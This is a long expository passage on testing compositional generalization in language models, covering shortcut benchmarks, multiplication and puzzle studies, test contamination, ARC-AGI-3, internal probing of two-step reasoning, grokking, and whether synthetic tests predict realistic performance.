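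Some of this is legitimate, because sentences can contradict each other without containing any nouns, as "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me" do. But on ANLI, which was designed to be hard for models, all four systems tested kept only about a quarter of their advantage. This suggests MNLI contains many pairs that a model can label without most of their content, and that newer models exploit them too, though less than RoBERTa did.

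### Multiplication and familiar fragments

While HANS tests one specific shortcut, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tests more broadly whether language models follow a general procedure when a problem takes many steps. It uses three tasks of adjustable size: multiplying numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers with the largest possible sum from a list, where no two chosen numbers can be adjacent in the list.

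They described each problem as a graph of small computations. To work out 7 × 49, for example, one first computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes down 3 and carries 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the 6 gives 34, so the answer is 343. Every intermediate number is a point in the graph, with arrows from the numbers used to compute it. Larger problems have longer chains of steps and more numbers to keep track of at once.

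GPT-4, the strongest model tested, got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. Its accuracy approached zero as the numbers grew to five digits. Errors in single steps explain part of the decline, since multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper takes nine one-digit products and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. But if independent errors in these products caused all the wrong answers on the three-digit problems, we would expect about 23% accuracy on the five-digit ones, so something else probably went wrong too.

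The researchers then fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. These included problems of up to three digits by three, or two by four, but not three by four. GPT-3 became almost perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. This pretrained model thus showed the same pattern as models trained on SCAN, which succeed on a random split but fail a test of productivity.

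Having the models write out every step did not help them solve larger problems, even when the training data showed the steps. Training much longer did not help either. The researchers continued long after accuracy on familiar sizes had stopped improving, for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000. Stopping training too early, which had made the Transformer look much less capable on COGS than it was, therefore doesn't explain this failure.

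Dziri and colleagues propose that the models match fragments of a problem to computations from their training data and combine the remembered results. They found that when a model answered correctly, the fragments needed for the problem had occurred much more often in training than when it answered wrongly. They also predicted which parts of an answer a model could get right without carrying out the full procedure. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so in 7 × 49 = 343, the final 3 comes from 7 × 9 = 63. The models learned such patterns, which can make a wrong answer look nearly right.

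The evidence that the models lacked a general procedure is that they could not extend their reuse of fragments to larger problems. Reuse alone is not a fault, because a person who multiplies on paper also relies on memorized products. Common fragments may also be easier, so the difference in frequency doesn't prove that exposure caused the correct answers. The fine-tuning results concern only GPT-3, which was already old in 2023. They don't set a limit for the models of 2026, which differ in size, training and the amount of reasoning they write before answering.

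### School problems with changed names and numbers

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, written by people, that need only basic arithmetic. Developers long used it to compare language models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, and ran 25 models on them.

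Scores varied across versions, although a learner that has worked out the method should do equally well on all of them. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

This spread shows that the models solved some versions of a problem and not others, but it does not show that they were unusually sensitive to the wording. If a model gets 85% of questions right and its errors fall at random, its score on a test of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically be about 16 points apart. The shared templates should reduce that gap somewhat, but a spread of 12 or 15 points is still about what random errors would produce.

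The direction of the change is harder to attribute to chance. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. One explanation is that the original questions were in the training data. However, the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the number of conditions in a problem. In one problem, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 per minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 per minute after that, for a total of $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24, and the hardest adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, which brings it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, and the drops got larger as the problems grew. The researchers take this as a sign of pattern matching. But if a model has some chance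 of error at every step, its accuracy will fall with length whatever method it uses, and the larger drops could also mean that the later conditions are harder to apply.

Accuracy dropped most when a problem included a remark that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview, one of the strongest models of 2024.

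Some models did no better after being shown eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the remark, although these gave the whole method. That supports the researchers' view that the models had learned to turn each number in a problem into an operation, which usually works in school problems. But someone reading the problem could reasonably suspect that the small kiwis matter, because school problems rarely include irrelevant details. The test therefore mixes arithmetic with a judgement about what the question means, and comparable scores from people would help to separate the two.

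### Puzzles that outgrow the answer sheet

From late 2024, developers released reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on four puzzles whose size can be increased step by step. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move.

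The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom.

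On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were far below their output limit. The models still failed when they were given an explicit algorithm for the solution. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

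*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) answered that the study had confused reasoning with the ability to write very long answers. Its acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check the main points for themselves. The study allowed each model up to 64,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. For the Tower of Hanoi, this works out as follows:

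| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens available per move | Chance of a perfect solution at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2,065 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 251 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 63 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 16 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2 | Near 0% |

With 15 disks, no model could list all the moves within the token limit, because each move names a disk and two pegs, which takes more than two tokens. The last column shows that a model that applies the right rule but makes one error in a thousand moves will also fail on most ten-disk puzzles, because one wrong move makes the whole solution wrong.

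Some of the river puzzles had no solution. For four or more pairs, the researchers used a boat that holds three people, which cannot get six or more pairs across. They counted a model as having failed if it gave no valid answer to one of these impossible puzzles.

These objections remove much of the evidence from the largest puzzles. But with ten disks, the length limit still allows 63 tokens per move, so it can't by itself explain failures there or on smaller puzzles. The shorter chains of thought could support either interpretation. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* attributes them to the approaching length limit, while the original study found that the shortening began well below it.

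On TranSGrid, a network could fail because it had to search for a solution. In the experiment with the explicit algorithm, the model no longer needs to search, so its failure must come from carrying out the steps. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting other forms of answer, to separate knowing a procedure from executing it. One such form would be a short program that prints the moves, which would leave ordinary code to handle the length, as with recursive harnesses.

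The models in this debate date from early 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about newer systems. Whatever the model, a larger puzzle requires a longer answer, gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and may be impossible to solve. A tester has to rule out all three explanations before attributing a failure to poor composition.

### Test items that appeared in training

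A realistic benchmark can overstate a model's ability because a shortcut such as word overlap works on any new item from the same source. Contamination, where the training data contain the test items, can have the same effect. It lets a model reproduce answers that it could not work out, like the lookup table on the 16-command grid.

Most training data is private, so outsiders often have to infer contamination from scores. The drop in scores from GSM8K to its reworded versions is one sign of contamination. Shojaee and colleagues point to another in AIME, a yearly mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the newer problems were, if anything, easier, but models did worse on them. The 2024 problems had been online longer and were more likely to be in the models' training data.

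Contamination can affect a benchmark's most prominent scores. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in published software, and a model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. Leading models had seen some of these problems in training. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*; Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

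The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty tests lower scores, whereas exposure raises them. The two defects can also interact, because a test that accepts only code close to the original repair will pass a model that has memorized the repair and fail one that found its own correct solution. By September 2026, Epoch AI had rated the benchmark "Flawed".

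Templates help against contamination because a program can use them to generate unlimited new items. But they don't protect a test from training that targets its format, as BERT's retraining on the HANS templates showed.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests, begun in 2019, are an attempt to stay ahead of this problem. In the first version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. The winning system in that year's competition scored 55.5%. A second version followed, with tasks that require combining several rules, and the best competition entry on it scored 24% in 2025.

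*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark's third version, warns that even carefully built fixed sets of puzzles become vulnerable once developers produce training data aimed at them. The new version therefore consists of interactive environments, somewhat like small video games. A system must learn how each environment works from its own actions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the environments require exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal.

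The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. A system that scores 0.5% could therefore have solved more than one environment in 200, but very inefficiently.

People could solve all the environments in ARC-AGI-3. At release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. The paper's April revision reported a best score of 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. At that time, *ARC-AGI-3* described the test as the only one of its kind that AI systems had not yet mastered.

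The gap closed within months. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The same model scored 97.5% on the first ARC-AGI, so its near-mastery of the old format did not fully carry over to the new one. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

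The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point difference reflects the software around the model, not later training. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model can fail at a chain of familiar tasks when its whole history stays in the prompt. A tester who had used only the standard harness might have attributed the missing 37 points to the network's reasoning, though better handling of its context recovered nearly all of them.

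The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is harder to interpret. Keeping the test environments private prevents a model from memorizing them, but a developer can still train on similar games, as the foundation's warning about earlier versions implies. The foundation also cannot list the combinations in a model's training data, as the designers of SCAN could. The scores therefore show that systems can now handle environments that earlier systems failed in March, but not how much those environments differ from anything in the training data.

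## Two-step questions and the evidence from inside the network

A correct answer doesn't show how a model found it. A model asked for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* might first retrieve the name Martin Scorsese and then his birth year, 1942. It might also go straight from the film to 1942, if its training text mentioned the two together often enough. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, because the model could have retrieved Scorsese and then failed on the second step.

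In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) asked language models to write a program that reproduces a set of examples. Each of the 16 examples turned a string of four letters into a 4 × 4 grid of symbols, and each letter controlled four cells. By their measure, a program that treats each letter separately has a table of size 40, while one that lists all 16 examples has a table of size 320. When each letter controlled four randomly placed cells, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programs that got nearly every example right, but their tables had an average size of 318, so the model had not found the rule linking letters to cells.

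A program that a model writes is still part of its behaviour and may not match how the network computes its own answers. Other researchers have therefore examined the numbers inside the network, mostly using two-step questions.

### The compositionality gap

Let x be a film, f(x) its director, and g(f(x)) the director's birth year. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right, x to f(x) and f(x) to g(f(x)), but gets x to g(f(x)) wrong. The paper's percentages are out of the cases in which the model gets both steps right.

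For example, suppose a model correctly answers both who directed a film and when that director was born for 60 of 100 films. If it gives the right birth year from the title alone for 36 of those 60, the gap is 24/60 = 40%. If it also gives the right year for five of the 40 films where it failed a step, it probably recalled those answers whole or guessed them. They don't change the gap, which is calculated only from the 60 films.

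Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022. They found that GPT-3 models often failed to combine facts they could recall separately, many of them about celebrities. Khandelwal and Pavlick extended the test to newer models and 18 tasks, including factual questions, arithmetic, translation and string editing. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. This model's accuracy on the separate steps of a task did not predict its accuracy on the whole question.

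The table shows the gap for other models, averaged over four of the tasks with 100 examples each:

| Comparison | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. The instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. When the reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, o4-mini improved a great deal and DeepSeek-R1 somewhat. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that the cause of o4-mini's improvement is hard to establish, because the model is proprietary and can use external tools.

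Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which contained ten solved examples and no instructions. A model given only film titles paired with years has to infer that these are the directors' birth years, even though release years would be a more natural guess. With instructions, a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size and reasoning, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. All these models came out by the spring of 2025, so the percentages may not describe current systems.

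### Looking for the intermediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick used a method called the logit lens to test whether a model retrieves the director as an intermediate step in finding the birth year. A Transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer updates these lists. After the last layer, a final step converts a list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to a list from a middle layer. If "Martin" gets one of the highest scores, the model has probably retrieved the director by that layer.

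The researchers scored each appearance of the intermediate answer by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second, and so on. They used the highest score in any layer to measure how clearly the answer appeared. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, they analysed the 12 tasks on which it got at least ten whole questions right, counting only questions whose steps it also got right.

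The network showed two kinds of processing. When the task was to translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared inside the network before the Spanish answer. Given "bogus", for example, the network went through "authentic" to "auténtico". But on the film task, the birth year appeared without any detectable sign of the director. Most examples clearly belonged to one kind or the other, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 on the measure. The network could process similar tasks differently. For example, it processed adding 10 to a number and doubling the result differently from adding 100 and doubling the result.

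Both kinds of processing produced correct answers, and which kind a model used was only weakly related to accuracy. The intermediate answer also appeared in many cases where the final answer was wrong, so models sometimes fail after a correct first step.

The arrangement of inputs and answers in a model's embeddings best predicted which kind of processing it used. For some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the embedding of any input gives roughly the embedding of the answer. The better such a shift fit a task, the less clearly the intermediate answer appeared. The fit accounted for 65% of this variation between tasks, and for 61% to 75% in four other models. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the network handles such a task as a single learned relation and composes two steps only when it has no such relation.

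This result is tentative because it rests on few tasks, and the 65% figure fell to 30% with another way of decoding the numbers. A good fit on a birth-year task may also be weak evidence. The embeddings of different years are probably similar, so a single shift could land near all of them without picking out the right one.

A network can contain the intermediate answer without using it, so Khandelwal and Pavlick tested for use by copying internal numbers from one run into another, a method called activation patching. While the network was translating the opposite of one word into Spanish, they inserted numbers from a run that translated the opposite of a different word into German. The original answer's score fell sharply, and the score of the Spanish word for the second opposite rose. The inserted numbers must therefore have carried the second opposite, and the network must have used it.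 But the German answer's score rose about as much, so the numbers also carried other information. The evidence was weaker for the other tasks.

Khandelwal and Pavlick expect that composing would help a model with new combinations, but the study doesn't test this. Testing it requires knowing which combinations are new to the model.

### Facts that the second step cannot reach

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers from scratch on made-up facts, so they knew which facts the networks had seen. Their main dataset had 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, or 40,000 in all. These single facts had the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The network trained on all of them and on about 274,000 two-step facts, which combined two single facts in the way "Barack's wife was born in 1964" does.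 But 2,000 of the single facts were never used in a two-step training fact.

One test used new two-step questions built from 38,000 of the single facts, which amounts to a random split. The other 2,000 facts had appeared in training only on their own, like "jump" in SCAN, and the second test used questions built entirely from these.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of its training facts right, but its accuracy on the random split had not risen above 9.2%. That accuracy then climbed to nearly 100% over about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such delayed generalization grokking. As on COGS, anyone who stopped training when the network seemed to have fully learned the training data would have missed the ability. On the questions built from the 2,000 held-out facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

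Generalization on the random split came sooner when training included more two-step facts for each single fact. More data at the same ratio made no difference. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) puts the minimum ratio at roughly 3.6 for networks of this type.

The same type of network did extend a comparison rule to held-out facts. The single facts gave properties such as a person's age, and the network had to determine which of two people was younger. After long training, it also succeeded when both ages had appeared in training only as single facts, not in comparisons.

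To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues combined the logit lens with experiments that swapped internal numbers between runs. In the two-step task, the lower layers retrieved the first fact, and Michelle was visible through the logit lens by layer 5 of 8. The upper layers then used Michelle to retrieve her birth year. But each layer of an ordinary Transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot look up a fact that only the lower layers store. A fact used in the second step needs another copy higher up, and making that copy does not improve training performance if the fact appears only by itself. On the held-out questions, the network retrieved the right intermediate entity but could not retrieve the second fact.

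When the network compares two ages, it can retrieve both at once in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough.

This account also suggests why grokking happens. Memorizing the whole training set means storing about 314,000 facts, while keeping two copies of each one-step fact means storing only 80,000. Training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so favours the solution that stores fewer facts. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner, as the account predicts.

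### Tests of the storage explanation

If separate layers are the problem, a network that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly should be able to use a fact in either step. Wang and colleagues saw some improvement with shared layers, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more fully on a dataset of the same size and design. A four-layer network that ran its layers once failed completely on the held-out questions. An ordinary eight-layer network also failed, although the logit lens showed the right intermediate entity. The four-layer network learned to generalize to them when it ran its layers twice, and it learned faster when it ran them four times.

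Extra loops also let these networks answer questions with more steps than any in training, which is a form of productivity. But too many loops made the answers worse, which limited how many steps the networks could handle.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the two steps separately in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*. Their ordinary Transformer eventually learned to use held-out facts in the first step but never in the second, as the storage explanation predicts. They also let some facts appear in two-step training questions, but never in the second position. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, although it could still use them first. The first-step success with held-out facts occurred when 20% of the single facts were held out, but not when 50% or 70% were.

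Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, offer another explanation: nothing in a set of single facts links Michelle as an answer to Michelle as the start of a question. When they added training items that repeat the intermediate entity, with "Michelle" as both input and output, ordinary Transformers could answer two-step questions without training on any. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that two-step answers are possible only when the training data includes such items.

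But these networks did not appear to take two steps. A one-layer model that cannot take steps in sequence got similar results by linking the first entity directly to the final answer. In this model, training links the input "Michelle" strongly to the outputs Michelle and 1964, and the input "Barack" to the output Michelle. Gradient descent favours solutions in which related inputs share structure, so "Barack" also becomes linked to 1964. Accuracy was nearly perfect with only one possible first relation and fell steadily as the number rose to nine.

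This result is consistent with the storage explanation, which concerns networks that retrieve one fact after another. Lin and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids the second retrieval and works mainly on simple data. Because a network can use this shortcut, success on held-out two-step questions doesn't prove that it composes.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that networks follow the same path on in-distribution questions whether or not they have grokked, but Wang and colleagues concluded that their network mostly memorized at first. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the newer one comes from networks that reuse their layers.

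The storage explanation may also account for why written-out reasoning helps. Once a model has written "Scorsese", the name is part of its input, and the lower layers can retrieve his birth year like any other single fact. According to *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025), an analysis by Johnston and Belrose supports this explanation. They argue that a model answering without written steps must often learn each fact twice, and that writing out the steps avoids this.

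### A perfect score without reusable parts

A network can also pass a structured test because its design happens to suit the task. *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) demonstrated this with pictures of one coloured object on a black canvas. The network had to move the object six pixels left or up in the Translate task, and turn it by 90 or 180 degrees in the Rotate task.

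Each task has eight combinations of two shapes, two colours and two actions, and training included four of them. The hardest test used the combination furthest from those in training, such as a blue cross moving left. The researchers scored the pictures by exact match.

On Translate, a Transformer got about 40% of the pictures right for the nearer new combinations and none for the furthest one. A network designed to copy whole rows and columns of pixels got 100% on both. But on Rotate, where moving whole lines is a poor way to turn a shape, the same design solved only some of the nearer combinations and didn't generalize meaningfully to the furthest one.

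The network's last layer shows which input pixel supplied each output pixel. On Translate, the network moved parts of the empty canvas along with the object. This doesn't affect the score, because the empty pixels are all black. A second object that had to stay in place would probably reveal the problem.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that the perfect score came from a bias they built into the network, and that the network had not learned to represent objects as reusable parts. The first conclusion is well supported, because a related network without the whole-line restriction did worse on Translate. The second depends on what counts as a part. The network's rule for "left" works with every shape and colour in the test, so its behaviour on Translate is systematic. But the network does not meet the stricter requirement of distinguishing the object from its background and being able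 to apply other actions to it.

Wiedemer and colleagues' guarantee for pictures of sprites also relied on structure the designers had built in, but that structure matched the process that made the pictures. Whole-line copying only imitates the movement of an object on an empty background.

### Information that a network holds but may not use

Tests of a network's internals can also look better than its scores. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the two on 12 language models and three tasks:

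| Task | The inference holds | The inference fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the adjective | A runner who set a new record set a record. | An alleged thief is a thief. |
| Carry the adjective over to a broader noun | A red car is a red vehicle. | A small elephant is a small animal. |
| Recognize a subtype | A trench coat is a coat. | A turncoat is a coat. |

Scores on the tasks varied widely, and larger or instruction-tuned models often did worse. On the first task, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 78 out of 100, but its instruction-tuned version scored 18. For the first two tasks, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the numbers inside each model. For the third, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the words were. The results of these internal tests were above chance across models and layers, and varied much less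 between versions of a model. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode how adjectives and nouns combine but don't consistently use this information in the tasks.

Both sides of this comparison are open to doubt. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on the second task. With this scoring method, a model gets 33.33 if it gives the same answer to every question and the two possible answers are correct equally often. Some of the low scores may therefore come from models that always answered the same way. The classifiers were trained on the correct answers, so they might have learned which adjectives, such as "alleged", usually make the inference fail. Learning this requires information about the adjective but not about how it combines with a noun. Dhar and colleagues note that their method doesn't show whether a model uses the information it contains.

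In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a network often contained information that it did not yet use. The logit lens recovered the right intermediate entity in 92% of cases while the network was still only memorizing. When the network began to generalize, its representations of the same entity, reached from different questions, became more alike, so the upper layers could treat them the same way. This similarity wasn't sufficient for generalization, because in larger networks it appeared well before accuracy rose.

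The logit lens can also miss information that a network uses, if the network stores it in a form that the final step cannot decode. "Direct" processing in Khandelwal and Pavlick's sense therefore means only that their methods found no intermediate answer. The order in which answers appear is also uncertain evidence. Lin and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which the final answer could become decodable at an earlier layer than the intermediate answer did, which is hard to reconcile with a simple sequence of two steps.

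Internal evidence is most convincing when it predicts what will happen if researchers change the network. Wang and colleagues traced a failure to the layers that store each fact, and Kohli and colleagues overcame it by letting the network reuse its layers. Researchers couldn't have inferred this remedy from the test score alone, because the score would be zero whether the network failed on the first step or the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why a particular design has or lacks an ability, and this result comes closer to one than a test score does. But the explanation so far covers only small networks trained on made-up facts, and the evidence from large pretrained models is much less direct.

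## Studies of whether synthetic tests predict realistic performance

Many of the failures described so far occurred in artificial languages or on made-up facts. Someone building a translation system needs to know whether these failures matter outside those settings. This is a question of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

Researchers make three different claims for synthetic tests. The ranking claim is that a model that beats another on the synthetic test will also beat it on realistic data. The improvement claim is that a change that raises a network's synthetic score will also make it better at realistic tasks. The diagnosis claim is that a failure on the synthetic test reveals a weakness that also causes failures elsewhere. One claim can hold without the others. For example, a weakness that affects one sentence in a thousand lowers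 a model's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a test could detect the weakness correctly and still be useless for ranking.

### Whether two tests rank models alike

Concurrence is the correlation between the scores that the same models get on two tests. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) introduced it to compare question-answering datasets in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* They trained each model design separately on each dataset, so the measure compares designs and training methods rather than individual trained networks.

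One way to compute it is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether the same one is ahead on both tests:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when the two rankings match, 0 when half of the pairs agree, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* applied this measure to tests of compositional generalization. The table shows the average accuracy of its six models on three splits with high compound divergence. SCAN is synthetic, while GeoQuery and Spider contain human-written questions that a model must translate into database queries. BART is a pretrained Transformer similar to T5, and Neural-BTG is a network with a built-in grammar for combining phrases.

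| Model | SCAN | GeoQuery | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained | 24.6% | 54.1% | 47.2% |
| BART, pretrained | 0.4% | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| Transformer | 1.1% | 37.9% | 7.5% |
| LSTM, reads in both directions | 12.2% | 37.1% | 6.0% |
| Neural-BTG | 1.8% | 36.9% | 5.5% |
| LSTM, reads in one direction | 5.9% | 35.8% | 4.6% |

Six models form 15 pairs. SCAN and GeoQuery rank seven pairs in the same order and eight in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is (7 − 8)/15 = −0.07. GeoQuery and Spider agree on all 15, so their tau is 1. The study's own figure for GeoQuery and Spider is below 0.7 because it also reflects variation between training runs. Four of the GeoQuery scores are within about two points of each other, so retraining can easily change their order.

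The full study compared 18 splits of four datasets (SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider), including an ordinary random split of each. The average concurrence between two different splits was 0.22, meaning that about 9 of the 15 pairs of models were in the same order, compared with 7.5 expected by chance. When the researchers compared a split with itself across training runs, the average was 0.76, or about 13 pairs, so even a perfect substitute for a test would not be expected to score much higher. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a concurrence of at least 0.7.

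Splits of the two human-written datasets agreed with each other much better (0.54 on average) than synthetic splits agreed with human-written ones (0.19) or with each other (0.22). Using the same kind of split on different datasets did not produce much agreement either. For example, the average concurrence across all four datasets was 0.16 for splits that tested longer outputs.

These figures seem to show that synthetic tests predict realistic performance poorly, but most of the evidence concerns SCAN. Eight of the ten synthetic splits come from it, so it accounts for 64 of the 80 pairings of a synthetic split with a human-written one. COGS had the highest average agreement with the other datasets, at 0.36. The researchers also replaced words with invented strings to remove the advantage of words familiar from pretraining. Nine pairings of COGS with GeoQuery then reached 0.7 or more, whereas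 none had among the original 18 splits.

SCAN's task also differs from that of the other datasets, since its outputs are actions rather than queries or logical forms. The two human-written datasets share a task as well as an origin, so the study cannot separate these two explanations for their agreement. The study is also inconsistent about this result, because the results section reports that human-written datasets agree much better, while the conclusion states that comparing datasets created in the same way does not increase consistency.

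Some of the highest concurrence values are less informative than they look. One SCAN split had a concurrence of 0.76 with Spider's random split, and all six models ranked in the same order on both by average score. But five of the six SCAN scores were between 0.0% and 1.1%, so the ranking depended on tiny differences between models that had almost completely failed.

Model rankings on GeoQuery's random split agreed closely with those on two of Spider's compositional splits, at 0.84 and 0.83. No synthetic split agreed as closely with any human-written one. In this study, models' ordinary scores on one set of human-written questions best predicted how they would rank on new combinations in another.

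Six models are too few to conclude much about any one pair of tests. If two tests ranked six models at random, tau would average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Averages over many pairs of tests vary less, but they all depend on the same six models.

None of the six is a large language model of the kind in use today, and concurrence depends on which models are compared. If a seventh model came first on every test, it would add six pairs of models ranked in the same order on every test, raising an average tau of 0.22 to about 0.44 with the tests unchanged. For this reason, a comparison of all models from 2018 to 2026 would probably show considerable agreement. Two tests might still disagree about the best current models, which are much closer in ability.

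### Synthetic tests that agree with human-written ones

Liu and colleagues showed that synthetic and realistic tests can agree for reading comprehension, in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. They compared 20 model designs from 2016 to 2020 on 32 benchmarks. The designs ranked similarly on six human-written benchmarks, with a rank correlation (tau) between 0.69 and 0.94 for each pair of benchmarks, although one focuses on arithmetic and another on combining facts from different places.

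The best-known synthetic benchmark, bAbI, did not rank models in the same order as the realistic benchmarks. It consists of short generated stories, for example about people picking things up and moving between rooms, with questions about where someone or something is. On most of its tasks, the models scored either nearly perfectly or close to chance. A test provides little information about how models rank if most of them get the same score, whatever ability it measures.

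The researchers then built synthetic benchmarks to find out what agreement between benchmarks requires. In one, each passage is 150 random words, and the question is a copy of the words around the answer, with some replaced by similar words, some moved and some deleted. A model can find the answer by approximate matching, without understanding anything. Among designs without pretraining, scores on this benchmark closely followed scores on SQuAD, a widely used benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles. Pretraining helps a great deal on SQuAD, but it did not help on the synthetic benchmark. It still did not help when the researchers replaced the random words with Wikipedia text, so the unnatural passages were not the main problem.

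Another benchmark predicted realistic performance for both kinds of design. Its passages string together facts from Wikidata, a public database, as in "Mae Jemison profession astronaut". The same person or relation appears under different names, and a question may refer to NASA as a "space agency". Liu and colleagues suggest that pretrained models do better on this benchmark because they more readily recognize such relations between words. When they removed the alternative names, every design scored nearly perfectly and the test no longer distinguished them.

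Agreement between the synthetic test and the realistic benchmark therefore depended on whether the synthetic test required skills that also help on the benchmark, and whether it was hard enough to separate the models. Natural-looking text was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. But all these comparisons used test questions from the same distribution as the training questions, so they do not show that a compositional test would agree with a realistic one.

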